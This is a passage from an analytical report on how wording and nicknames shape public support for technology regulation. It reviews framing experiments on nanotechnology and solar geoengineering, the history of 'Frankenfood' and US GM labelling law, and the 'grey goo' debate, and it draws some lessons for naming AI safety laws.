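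The difference between the British and American results may also be due to chance. With 412 people, the British estimate of 0.2 standard deviations has a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.4. With roughly 330 people in each American group, the margin of error is about 0.15. A true effect of 0.1 standard deviations in both countries could easily have produced one significant result and one null. Together, the studies suggest that likening a technology to something natural has a small effect on support, and possibly none.

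### Risks and benefits of nanotechnology

Michael Cobb, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, tested more direct frames than analogies on nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He ran the experiment within a 2004 telephone survey of 1,536 American adults. Everyone heard a short definition of nanotechnology, and some also heard about its specific benefits, its specific risks, or the general merits or failings of science.

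Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, found that framing had consistent but not especially large effects. Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, a review for American science museums, puts the largest change in attitudes at about 10%. Hearing about health risks made people less hopeful, and hearing about health benefits made them less angry, each by 9 or 10%. Even among people who had heard about the health benefits, only about half thought the benefits would outweigh the risks.

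Specific claims had more influence than general ones. Schütz and Wiedemann (2008) report in *Framing effects on risk perception of nanotechnology* that more people in Cobb's experiment expected the risks to outweigh the benefits after hearing about health dangers, or about several economic and environmental dangers. A negative description that named no particular risk had no effect. Cobb also found that claims about benefits were only somewhat less persuasive than claims about risks.

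This pattern fits persuasion better than a reflex to pleasant or unpleasant words, because if tone alone moved people, the vague criticism should have worked too. It suggests that describing an AI rule with a specific claim, such as "this test would catch a model that helps people make weapons", could persuade people more than "this is responsible innovation", but would also give opponents something definite to dispute.

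*Language matters* (2011), a national survey experiment, found that people who read a definition of nanotechnology based on its applications supported it more than people who read one covering its risks and benefits. But the definition with risks and benefits also left people feeling that they needed more information. A company seeking customers would prefer the definition based on applications, while a public body seeking informed consent has reason to prefer the one that covers risks and benefits.

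Some specific claims have no effect. Schütz and Wiedemann gave 194 people in Innsbruck, Austria, most of them students, a short text on nanotechnology that promised medical, economic or environmental benefits and said that either large multinational companies or small and medium-sized ones would profit. Participants then estimated the probability of six dangers, from toxic particles to robots that escape human control. The kind of benefit made no significant difference to their estimates, but the kind of company did. Schütz and Wiedemann suggest that people who know nothing about a technology judge its risks by something they do know about, such as big business. The sample was small and 79% female, so the finding is tentative, but it is consistent with Cobb's survey. According to Flagg, three-quarters of the people in that survey who had heard about risks unrelated to health expressed low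 trust in the industry's leaders, compared with about half of Americans in general.

### When one text divides its readers

All these results are averages, and an average effect of zero can mean either that a text changed no one's view or that it pushed half its readers one way and half the other. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, designed an experiment that could distinguish between these two cases.

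At the time, the few Americans who had heard much about nanotechnology tended to like it, and some researchers expected everybody else to like it too as they learned more. Kahan and colleagues called this the "rational enlightenment" hypothesis. Their rival hypothesis was cultural cognition, the tendency to believe factual claims about risk that fit one's values. For example, people who resent big business easily believe that an industrial product is dangerous, but those who admire free markets find this hard to accept because it would justify restrictions on commerce.

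In December 2006 the researchers surveyed 1,862 American adults. The procedure was as follows:

1. They measured each person's values on two scales. One ran from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian.
2. About 1,500 people read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology.
3. About 350 others read the definition and two further paragraphs, in random order. One listed benefits, including better treatments for disease, cheaper energy and stain-resistant clothing. The other listed concerns, including harm from breathing in nanomaterials and invisible devices that could spy on people.
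4. Everyone then judged whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and by how much.

People who read the same extra paragraphs reacted differently depending on their values. Compared with people who had read only the definition, those with hierarchical and individualist values moved toward seeing nanotechnology as safe, and those with egalitarian and communitarian values moved toward seeing it as dangerous. This counts against the first hypothesis, which predicted that the extra paragraphs would make readers more favourable overall.

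The researchers also concluded that knowing about nanotechnology doesn't cause people to like it. People with pro-technology values both like it and seek out news about it. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that anyone who inferred from polls that familiarity increases support had "been confusing cause with effect".

This limits what anyone can claim about a wording that raises average support. Suppose a description of AI licensing raises it by four points. Support might have risen by four points in every group, or risen by twelve in one half of the population and fallen by four in the other. In the second case, the campaigner has gained supporters but also helped turn licensing into a dispute between two camps. Readers who see only the average can't tell which happened. Subgroup analysis requires many more people than estimating the average does, because the sample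 has to be divided. Kahan's 350 readers, for example, were split among four cultural types.

The experiment doesn't prove that every text divides people, though, because it compared some information with almost none, not one wording with another. Kahan and colleagues expected polarization only "absent some calculated effort" to present the technology in a way that appeals to people with different values. The same Pew Charitable Trusts release calls for communicators to plan for several audiences. The experiment didn't test whether such an effort would succeed.

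Whether people have already heard of a technology can also affect how they respond to a text about it. In a later survey by Cobb on using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, information about risks made people who had already heard of nanotechnology more supportive and those who hadn't slightly less supportive, according to NC State. One possible reason is that informed people already suspected there were risks and trusted a source that admitted them.

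The source of a message can affect support more than its framing. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) describes a conjoint experiment, a survey in which researchers vary several features of a message at once to measure each one's effect. In it, 2,000 American voters read that solar geoengineering would complement cuts in emissions, replace them, or weaken the will to make them. The message came from a source on their own political side or the other. Whether the source shared the voter's party strongly affected support and outweighed any effect of the framing.

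### When people hear both sides

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued that when frames compete, the outcome depends on each frame's strength, meaning how persuasive people find it. According to Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland's summary of that research, two opposing frames of equal strength cancel out, leaving opinion where it would have been if people had heard neither.

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2022) tested the prediction in *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering*. They wrote one argument for a solar geoengineering research programme, citing "top American scientists" and describing the technology as something that could be a fast and fairly cheap way to buy time. They wrote another against it, on the grounds that the technology could change rainfall, cause droughts and famines, and damage the ozone layer. Before the main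 experiment, 102 people rated how effective each argument was on a seven-point scale, regardless of their own opinion. The averages were 4.92 and 4.81, so the two were about equally strong.

In July 2021 the researchers assigned 1,075 Americans to eight groups, including one that read only a neutral definition. Compared with that group, people who read the argument in favour were no more supportive of the research. Support was 0.85 points out of seven lower among those who read the argument against it, and 0.60 points lower among those who read both, although the predicted difference for reading both was zero. With about 135 people per group, the gap between 0.85 and 0.60 may be due to chance, so it isn't clear that adding the favourable argument reduced the drop in support.

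A flaw in the design could account for part of this. People who read both arguments always read the favourable one first, and they may have given more weight to the one they read last. But the order can't explain why the favourable argument failed on its own. Perhaps people already assume that scientists who propose a technology expect it to be useful, so they learn little from praise but something new from a list of possible disasters. The negative argument lost more than half its effect when the article also explained how scientific research helps people to solve problems and make informed decisions. Explaining the reason for doing research therefore seems to have helped, although praising the technology did not.

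The negative argument also reduced support by a similar amount among Republicans, independents and Democrats. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kahan and colleagues, because party isn't the same as cultural outlook, and the article listed frightening consequences without naming a politician or asking readers to take sides about business or government. Raimi told Resources Radio that the subject has since become partisan in the United States, so the same text might divide people now. Overall opinion may also have shifted. Large majorities were favourable in 2016, whereas the national survey of 3,076 people in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* found more opposition than support. However, the two surveys worded their questions differently.

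Cobb found benefits nearly as persuasive as risks, so negative frames don't always have a clear advantage. These findings are even harder to apply to AI safety proposals, because such proposals restrict a technology instead of promoting one. Frightening claims about AI would increase support for a licensing law, while frightening claims about jobs or medical advances lost because of the law would reduce it. Experiments on solar geoengineering can't show which claims would have the larger effect.

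### Five days later

To find out how long such effects last, Bolsen, Palm and Luke surveyed their participants again after five days, and 90% responded. In the first round, about 2,000 Americans had read a neutral explanation of stratospheric aerosol injection, the release of reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Three of the four groups then read an additional text. The positive text mentioned volcanoes. The negative text called the technology unproven, risky and open to misuse. The "strong negative" text made similar points more emotionally, alluding to Hansel and Gretel, referring to "rogue actors" who might "hack the planet", and suggesting that oil companies were after profits.

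The table gives the difference from the group that read only the neutral explanation, in points on a seven-point scale. The later figures are for people who read no further arguments in the second round.

| Text read in the first round | Support for the technology, at once | Support after five days | Support for research, at once | Support for research after five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.30 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
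| Negative | −1.04 | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| Strong negative | −1.17 | −0.33 | −0.93 | −0.31 |

The negative text had one of the largest effects in this literature, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Within five days the effect had disappeared, except for a slightly stronger belief that the technology might distract society from a permanent solution. An advocate who saw only the immediate results would have greatly overestimated the text's lasting effect.

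Bolsen and colleagues report that the effect of the positive text disappeared as well, but their figures don't establish that. After five days, more than half of the original gain in support remained, as did nearly all of the gain in support for research. Neither remaining gain was statistically significant, mainly because the second-round groups were less than half the size of those in the first round. The true effect on support after five days could have been anything from slightly negative to a gain of about half a point.

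The strong negative text is the exception. At first it had hardly more effect than the plain one, but some of its effect lasted, perhaps because vivid stories are easier to remember than lists of objections. The evidence for a lasting effect is thin because Bolsen and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. Under the usual two-sided test, the lasting drop in general support would still be significant, but the drop in support for research would not.

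In the second round, the researchers told half the participants that leading American scientists recommended studying the technology. This message alone didn't raise support for the technology or for the research. People who had also read the positive text five days earlier supported research 0.28 points more than people who had read neither message. Among those who had read the strong negative text, the loss of support was no longer detectable. A second message may reinforce or offset the effect of the first, though each of these groups had only about 200 to 240 people.

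Five days is a short time, but a single reading is also unusually little exposure. Before writing their texts, Bolsen and colleagues examined 71 American news stories about solar geoengineering from 2014 to 2022 and found that 87% discussed its risks or safety, mostly stressing the risks. Someone who follows the news would meet the negative argument repeatedly, which might renew its effect before it faded.

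## "Frankenfood" and the regulation of genetically modified food

An experiment can show that a name changes people's answers, but not that it changes the law. "Frankenfood", a hostile nickname for genetically modified (GM) food, seems to have done both. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, just as the nickname was becoming common, and in 2009 a contributor to The Society Pages, a sociology website, called it "an excellent example of the way in which words matter". Judging whether the nickname had these effects requires knowing when people started using it and what else had already turned Europeans against GM food.

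### A letter about tomatoes

In May 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that most genetically engineered crops would not need case-by-case review before sale. Sheldon Krimsky criticized the decision in the *New York Times* on 1 June, and on 16 June the newspaper printed a letter agreeing with him from Paul Lewis, a professor of English at Boston College. If scientists wanted to sell people "Frankenfood", Lewis joked, perhaps it was time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". Barrett (1999), in *new term?*, reproduced the whole letter for a mailing list of people who study American English. On the same list, Shapiro (1999), in *Frankenfood*, reported that a search of the Nexis newspaper database left no doubt that Lewis had coined the word. Lewis also confirmed this to the *Boston Globe* later in 1992.

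The comparison with Frankenstein is older than the word "Frankenfood". Word Histories' *‘Frankenstein food’* lists earlier examples, most of them about ordinary industrial food. In 1969 a letter to a newspaper in Yonkers, New York, attacked "Frankenstein food technologists" for bleaching flour and adding chemicals. A 1971 Weight Watchers column instead used "Frankenstein foods" to mean foods that a dieter couldn't resist, such as French fries. In 1973 the president of the British Naturopathic and Osteopathic Association warned that factory-made food might cause horrors that would make Frankenstein "pale into insignificance". As late as June 1994, a *Newsday* reader's complaint about "Frankenstein food" added GM tomatoes to a list that already included irradiated strawberries and hormone-fed chickens.

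These writers disliked artificial food before any GM food was on sale, and some people then put GM food in the same category. This is attitude extension, but the attitude came before the nickname "Frankenfood", which expressed it. Someone without that worry might have found the name funny and still bought a GM tomato.

### From campaign groups to newspapers

*Focus On Metaphors* (Hellsten, 2003) traced the use of "Frankenfood" on the web. According to the summary in *Measuring the Meaning of Words in Contexts* (Leydesdorff and Hellsten, 2006), the word became popular only after 1998, six years after Lewis's letter. Campaign groups such as Organic Consumers in the United States and Friends of the Earth in Britain began using it to call for consumer action. Monsanto, the leading seller of GM seed, responded to the campaigns, and *The Times* of London treated the subject as a political issue.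 People in online discussion groups also used the word.

Campaigners used the word to stir up emotions that would lead to action, people in discussion groups used it to name a worry they already had, and journalists used it as a short, catchy way to refer to a political dispute. Even opponents of strict regulation picked it up. Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, used it in the title of *The real curse of Frankenfood* (*Nature Biotechnology*, February 1999). The campaign groups stopped using the word in 2000, and by 2001 it had faded from public debate.

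Leydesdorff and Hellsten also counted web pages, but their counts are poor evidence of how often people used the word. A search found 125 pages for 1996, 957 for 1999 and about 45,000 for 2003, by which time the word had supposedly faded. The search accepted any page that contained both "Frankenstein" and "food", so the results included clippings from a Turkish newspaper and reviews of a book on the philosophy of technology. The web was also growing quickly. Their evidence for the decline is that titles from 1999 formed clear clusters of related words and titles from 2003 did not, but this difference may reflect the search more than the debate. The dates on which campaign groups adopted and dropped the word are more informative.

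### Which came first

| Years | Use of the word | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1992 | Lewis coins "Frankenfood" in June 1992 | A 1990 directive requires official consent for each GM organism before its release | The FDA exempts most engineered crops from case-by-case review in May 1992 |
| 1994–1995 | British newspapers print "Frankenstein food" | The Co-op, a British retailer, refuses to stock GM tomato products | The Flavr Savr, a slow-softening GM tomato, goes on sale in May 1994 |
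| 1996–1997 | Little organized use | GM tomato purée and soya go on sale; Austria and Luxembourg ban a GM maize; the first EU labelling rules for GM food take effect | Farmers begin planting GM soya and maize on a large scale |
| 1998–1999 | Campaign groups adopt the word, and newspapers follow | British newspapers campaign against GM food; the EU stops approving new GM crops | Planting continues |
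| 2000–2004 | Campaign groups drop the word | Approvals resume and stricter labelling rules apply in 2004 | Congress and the FDA require no general GM label |

Lewis coined "Frankenfood" before most of the events in the European column, but it became popular only after many of them. Two years before his letter, European governments had already chosen to examine GM organisms case by case. In April 1997, about 1.2 million Austrians, more than a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. British newspapers had not yet begun their campaign, and an English pun is unlikely to have caused a petition in a German-speaking country.

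British sales of GM tomato purée offer a more direct test of whether the nickname put shoppers off. In December 1994, according to Word Histories, London's *Evening Standard* reported that the seed company Zeneca wanted to sell GM tomato paste and ketchup, and that critics had dubbed such products "Frankenstein Food". Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from Zeneca's tomatoes in February 1996, with a label that identified it as genetically modified. It cost less than ordinary purée and sold well for more than two years. Sales collapsed only in the second half of the late-1990s controversy over GM food, and the shops withdrew the purée in 1999. The nickname was in print before the launch and did not prevent the purée's early success, although many buyers may never have heard it.

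The argument began in August 1998, when the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. His institute suspended him. In February 1999 a group of scientists defended him, and several newspapers, including the *Daily Mail*, the *Express* and the *Independent on Sunday*, campaigned against GM food. "Frankenstein food" became common in headlines. That June, five governments announced they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. People call the result a *de facto* moratorium because no law suspended approvals.

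The nickname could have influenced opinion during those months. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that support for GM food fell in most member countries between its 1996 and 1999 surveys. But Pusztai's claims, the newspaper campaigns and the spread of the nickname all happened between those two surveys, so the results can't separate their effects.

### Other reasons for European resistance

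Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is the usual alternative explanation. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The first shipments of GM soya reached Europe that autumn, and officials said it was safe too. People had good reason to doubt them, regardless of the name used for the soya.

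BSE can't be the whole explanation. The tomato purée went on sale a month before the government's admission and continued to sell well afterward. Austria, where opposition was among the strongest in Europe, had no case of BSE in its own cattle until 2001. The crisis may have made the public quicker to believe later accusations against regulators, even if it didn't immediately turn people against GM food.

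Distrust of companies may have mattered as much. American exporters mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, and because soya is an ingredient in many processed foods, European shoppers could hardly avoid it. The tomato purée, by contrast, was labelled and sold next to an ordinary alternative. The Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe project (PABE) found that ordinary people neither accepted nor rejected the technology outright, and did not demand zero risk. They wanted to know who benefited, who had made the decision, why nobody had told them, and why they had no effective choice about buying it, questions that a better name would not have answered.

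The lack of visible benefits is another possible explanation. The purée was cheaper, but most GM soya had been altered to survive a weedkiller, which helped farmers but not the people who ate it. The Co-op said it refused GM tomato products in 1994 because it didn't think they were any better than normal ones. It also wanted labels on all GM produce, which the government considered unnecessary.

Concern about naturalness is harder to separate from the nickname. "Frankenfood" implies that GM food is unnatural, so anyone the word persuades is probably responding to that claim as well. That makes it an emphasis frame as much as a name. In the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, Europeans objected less to crops that contained only genes from plants they could have crossed with naturally than to crops with genes from very different species. People were therefore judging what scientists had done to the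 plant as well as its name.

### The country where the word began

Comparing Europe with the United States suggests that the word "Frankenfood" alone was not enough to turn a country against GM food. The word first appeared in one of America's most prominent newspapers, and American campaign groups used it after 1998, yet American farmers planted GM crops on a vast scale. By the time the debate was "finally moving stateside", as LA Weekly put it, more than 60% of supermarket products were thought to contain GM ingredients.

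American campaigners also had an alarming story about a popular insect. In May 1999 a letter in *Nature* reported that pollen from GM maize might harm the larvae of monarch butterflies. Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists quickly issued press releases, and the biotechnology industry replied in August. Leydesdorff and Hellsten found that the two groups replaced "larvae" with the more familiar "caterpillar", whereas the industry kept "larvae". Although the American public heard the story in everyday words, the government didn't stop approving GM crops.

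The comparison also weakens two of the rival explanations. American shoppers saw few benefits from GM food. Even the Flavr Savr tomato, which Calgene promoted for its taste, didn't yet have "all the back-yard flavor", as the president of Calgene's tomato business admitted to Seabrook in *Tremors in the Hothouse*. Americans and Europeans both worried about artificial food, and some of the earliest complaints linking Frankenstein to the food industry came from Americans. Neither factor can explain the difference unless it was much stronger in Europe.

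George Gaskell and colleagues, in *Worlds Apart?* (1999), compared surveys from 1996 and 1997 and found that Americans supported GM food more than Europeans did and trusted their regulators more. The surveys took place before campaign groups adopted "Frankenfood", so the difference predates the word's popularity.

Political institutions differed too, and such differences can affect whether public doubts lead to a moratorium. In the EU, a few national governments could hold up approvals that others wanted. In the United States, the FDA had settled its general policy before the first product went on sale, and opponents would have needed a new law or a court ruling to reverse it. Many Americans also had doubts about GM food. In a 2013 *New York Times* poll, 93% wanted it labeled, and a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015 found that only 37% thought it safe to eat, compared with 88%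 of scientists.

"Frankenfood" may still have had an effect. Few Americans can have read Lewis's letter, whereas millions of British readers saw "Frankenstein food" in headlines for weeks. Repetition by trusted newspapers may have added to the alarm or kept the subject in the news. But the comparison shows that the word alone was not enough to cause the resistance, and the dates make it unlikely that the word started the resistance in Europe.

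### Labels in Vermont

The argument in the United States eventually turned to labels. Food companies feared that shoppers would read any mention of genetic engineering as a warning. Voters in California in 2012 and in Washington State in 2013 narrowly rejected labelling laws after expensive industry campaigns against them. Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Companies had to print a plainly worded phrase such as "produced with genetic engineering".

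Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk used this law to test the companies' fear in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018). Kolodinsky had been surveying people in Vermont, and Lusk had been surveying people across the country. Together they had answers from about 7,800 people between 2014 and 2017, who rated their attitude to GM food on a five-point scale. Comparing Vermont before and after the law would not have been enough, because opinion might have been changing everywhere. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont:

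$$\text{effect of labels} = (V_{\text{after}}-V_{\text{before}})-(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})$$

Here $V$ is average opposition in Vermont and $U$ is average opposition in the rest of the country. Mandatory labels reduced opposition to GM food by an estimated 19%.

The calculation assumes that opinion in Vermont would otherwise have changed as it did elsewhere, which is hard to check with only one state under the law. Vermont had argued about GM food for years, and its residents may have relaxed because they had won rather than because they had read the labels. The two researchers' surveys were also separate, so a change in how either survey reached people could affect the result. In one respect, the study probably underestimated the labels' effect. General Mills and several other large companies found it impractical to print packages for Vermont alone, so they put the labels on food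 sold nationwide, which may have reassured people in other states too.

Kolodinsky and Lusk didn't compare different wordings, so their study can't show that "genetic engineering" is a good name. But it is evidence against the assumption that people will turn against a product whose label names something they distrust. The label gave shoppers a choice, which PABE's participants had said they lacked. Being able to avoid a product may make people feel more in control of the risk, even if they keep buying it.

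### "Bioengineered"

Vermont's law lasted four weeks. On 29 July 2016 President Obama signed a federal law that required GM labels nationwide but barred states from requiring their own. Opponents of the federal law called it the DARK Act, for "Deny Americans the Right to Know", chiefly because it let companies use a digital code instead of words on the package. By then both sides were choosing names carefully, and the government used "bioengineered" as its term for GM food.

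Judge Collins (2025), in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, describes how "bioengineered" came to be used on food labels. Congress used the word in the law for food containing genetic material that scientists had altered in the laboratory, if the change couldn't be produced by conventional breeding and didn't occur in nature. But it also allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to choose a "similar term" for labels. "Genetically engineered", "genetically modified organism" and "GMO" were all in common use at the time. After receiving about 14,000 public comments on its proposed rules, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) decided in December 2018 that every label must use "bioengineered". It argued that Congress had used the term, that it described the technology clearly and accurately, and that a single term would prevent confusion. The rules became fully mandatory in January 2022.

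Food retailers and campaign organizations sued in July 2020, arguing in part that shoppers knew the food as "GMO" and might not recognize it under another name. The official term may also be gentler, since people in the United States and China have responded better to "biotechnology" than to names that mention genes, though those experiments tested a different word. The district court rejected the argument about recognition in 2022, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals did the same in October 2025, holding that the USDA had reasonably considered the relevant issues.

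The ruling doesn't show that shoppers understand "bioengineered". Under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, the judges considered whether the agency had given adequate reasons for a permissible choice, not whether it had made the best one. Congress had ordered a study of whether shoppers could use digital codes, and the USDA concluded from it that the codes didn't give them adequate access to the information in ordinary shops. In a comparable study of the word, researchers would have asked shoppers what they thought a "bioengineered" food was.

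Companies still can't satisfy the law with "GMO" alone. They may print it alongside "bioengineered", but the 2018 rules already allowed them to add other terms. Natural Grocers, the retailer that led the case, nevertheless lists the name among its victories because companies may print "GMO" on their packages.

The plaintiffs won on two issues that probably affect shoppers more than the name does. The USDA had exempted highly refined ingredients, such as corn oil and sugar, from labeling if tests could no longer detect altered genetic material in them. The Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) estimates that these make up about 70% of all GM ingredients. The group represented the plaintiffs and has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would leave a large share of GM food without a required label. The appeals court held that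 the USDA had made a legal error, because failing to detect the material didn't establish that the food contained none. The EU has required labels on refined oil from GM crops since 2004, whether or not tests can detect the alteration. The court also ordered an end to the rules that let companies rely on a digital code or a text message.

On 3 August 2026 the district court set 1 January 2028 as the date when the exclusion for undetectable material and both digital options will lose their legal force, even if the USDA has not replaced them by then (Haynes Boone, *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes*, 2026). The judge refused the department's request for another year. According to Begley and Schultz's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline* (2026), the department planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food in the summer of 2026 and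 new rules on digital labels in spring 2027. By 26 August, Haynes Boone noted, it had not sent a proposal for the required White House review.

This dispute suggests that people drafting an AI safety law should worry about its definitions at least as much as its title. Critics of the food rules objected to the word on the label, but whether many products needed a label depended on the definition. A law on "frontier AI testing" could have a clear, popular name and still leave most of the relevant systems untested if legislators defined "frontier AI" narrowly.

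The official term has not replaced "GMO" in public use. The law requires the word "bioengineered", but Zimmerman (2026) reported the August decision to the food industry under the headline *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*. From 2028, shoppers may find "bioengineered" on many more soft drinks and snacks, including brands they have bought for years. Some may learn that it means "GMO" and transfer their old attitude to the new name, while others may decide that a food they already eat can't be so bad.

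## "Nanobots", "grey goo" and nanotechnology policy

While Europe was still arguing about GM food, some of the same campaigners turned to nanotechnology, and British newspapers printed another alarming nickname, "grey goo". It meant a mass of microscopic robots that copy themselves until they have consumed every living thing. Unlike GM food, which was already on sale, such robots did not exist, and many chemists doubted that anyone could build them. The history of the name therefore shows the effect a vivid term can have when the danger is remote and perhaps impossible.

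### Drexler's assemblers

The idea comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules and position them to bond in exactly the right place. In principle, they could build almost any object with atomic precision. One assembler would take far too long to make anything visible, so Drexler suggested that assemblers could first copy themselves. Starting from one, their number would double each round, reaching $2^{30}$, or about a billion, after 30 rounds.

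If the copying escaped human control, a small accident could become a global one by the same arithmetic. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could "spread like blowing pollen" and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Drexler called this the "gray goo" problem. He meant that the machines could displace all life while being no more admirable than a weed, not that they would be grey or sticky. Drexler's book gave the scenario only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but popular outlets such as *Omni* magazine soon spread it. Freitas preferred "global ecophagy", which never caught on.

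### One word for two fields

Drexler called his proposal "nanotechnology". The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used the word in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler's book made it famous. Chemists and materials scientists then adopted it for their work on carbon nanotubes, fine powders and coatings. The US government later defined nanotechnology as the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). That definition covers both an ingredient in sunscreen and a self-copying robot, or "nanobot".

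The shared word helped materials scientists at first. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in January 2000, and Congress appropriated about $21.8 billion for it through the 2016 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some politicians presented self-replication as a benefit. The New Atlantis, an American journal, quotes a congressman who looked forward in 2003 to "an age of self-replication". It argued that lawmakers were paying for Drexler's vision and would never have spent billions on stain-resistant trousers. The journal sympathized with Drexler and had no direct evidence of lawmakers' motives, but its argument suggests why scientists found it hard to separate their field from "grey goo", since the book that raised the fear had also created much of the excitement.

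By 2003 Drexler had given up the word "nanotechnology" and was calling his goal "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it from everything else sold under the old name. He also tried "zettatechnology", with little success.

### Joy, Crichton, the ETC Group and the Prince

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He took Drexler's scenario seriously and argued that researchers should give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in November 2002. University of Toronto Magazine describes the novel's villains as swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that infect people.

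The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization that had opposed GM crops under an earlier name, wanted a moratorium for a more ordinary reason. The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002) records that the group first demanded one in July, four months before *Prey*, citing reports that nanoparticles had turned up in the livers of laboratory animals and objecting that no regulator was responsible for them. The group's longer report, *The Big Down* (January 2003), said it preferred the name "Atomtechnology". Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group was now asking for a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing as well as a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

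ETC Group also used the frightening images. Its *Green Goo* (2003) called grey goo "plausible" and added a biological version, in which engineered organisms would get out of control. But in a statement that April, the group returned to particles, which were already in sunscreens and cosmetics without separate safety tests, and by 2004 it dismissed grey goo as a red herring. The images may have reduced its credibility with some experts. Kevin Ausman, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told the Taipei Times (2003) that ETC was the first non-scientific group to address the toxicity of nanomaterials, but he was dismayed by its warnings about green goo.

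Prince Charles's part in the story is often misreported. Journalists turned his worry about inadequate testing of nanotechnology into a story about robots. In spring 2003 newspapers announced that he feared grey goo, and Highfield (2003), in *Small cause for concern*, wrote in *The Spectator* that swarms of "nanomachines" were the Prince's "great worry". In July 2004 the Prince wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and didn't believe that such robots would devour the planet. *When small is not always beautiful* reports his stated concern that nanotechnology, without proper supervision, could "offer similar upsets" to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

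### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was Drexler's most prominent critic. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduces their exchange of letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published on 1 December 2003. It developed as follows:

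1. Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.
2. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein builders) already do.
3. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that nothing working in water could make steel or a crystal of silicon.
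4. Drexler said that he was proposing a dry factory, with conveyors and positioning devices under computer control, and no swarms of roaming nanobots.
5. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler had never shown that the list of reliable reactions was more than very short.

Drexler cited calculations, and Smalley relied on what chemists knew about reactions. Smalley's argument was a strong reason for doubt but not a proof of impossibility, and neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute.

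Smalley also worried publicly about his field's reputation. Drexler quotes him as urging that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the federal programme should go forward. In his last letter Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He based this on a talk at schools near Houston, for which hundreds of pupils had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Smalley read the best 30. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he said most of those pupils were deeply worried. Thirty selected essays by enthusiasts can't show what the public thought, but they evidently affected Smalley.

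He seems to have believed both that assemblers were impossible and that talking about them was harmful. His concern for the field doesn't show that his chemical objections were a pretext. He had published those objections two years earlier, and he said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work on nanotechnology.

### What Congress changed

Two days after the letters appeared, President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The House of Representatives had passed its own version in May by 405 votes to 19. Comparing the final act with the House committee's bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, shows what happened to Drexler's proposal.

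| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Final law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Study of feasibility | "Molecular manufacturing", including its likely timing and a research agenda | "Molecular self-assembly" |
| Study of safety | "Safe nanotechnology" | "Responsible development of nanotechnology" |
| Self-replicating machines and their release into nature | Part of the safety study | Still part of the safety study |
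| "Distribution of molecular manufacturing development" | Part of the safety study | Absent |

In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a pattern, as water does when it freezes. People already knew this was feasible, so a study to establish it was unnecessary. Two consultants, Tim Harper and Paul Holister, assumed that the drafters had made a mistake, but the journalist Howard Lovy called the change deliberate in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), a post on his blog Nanobot.

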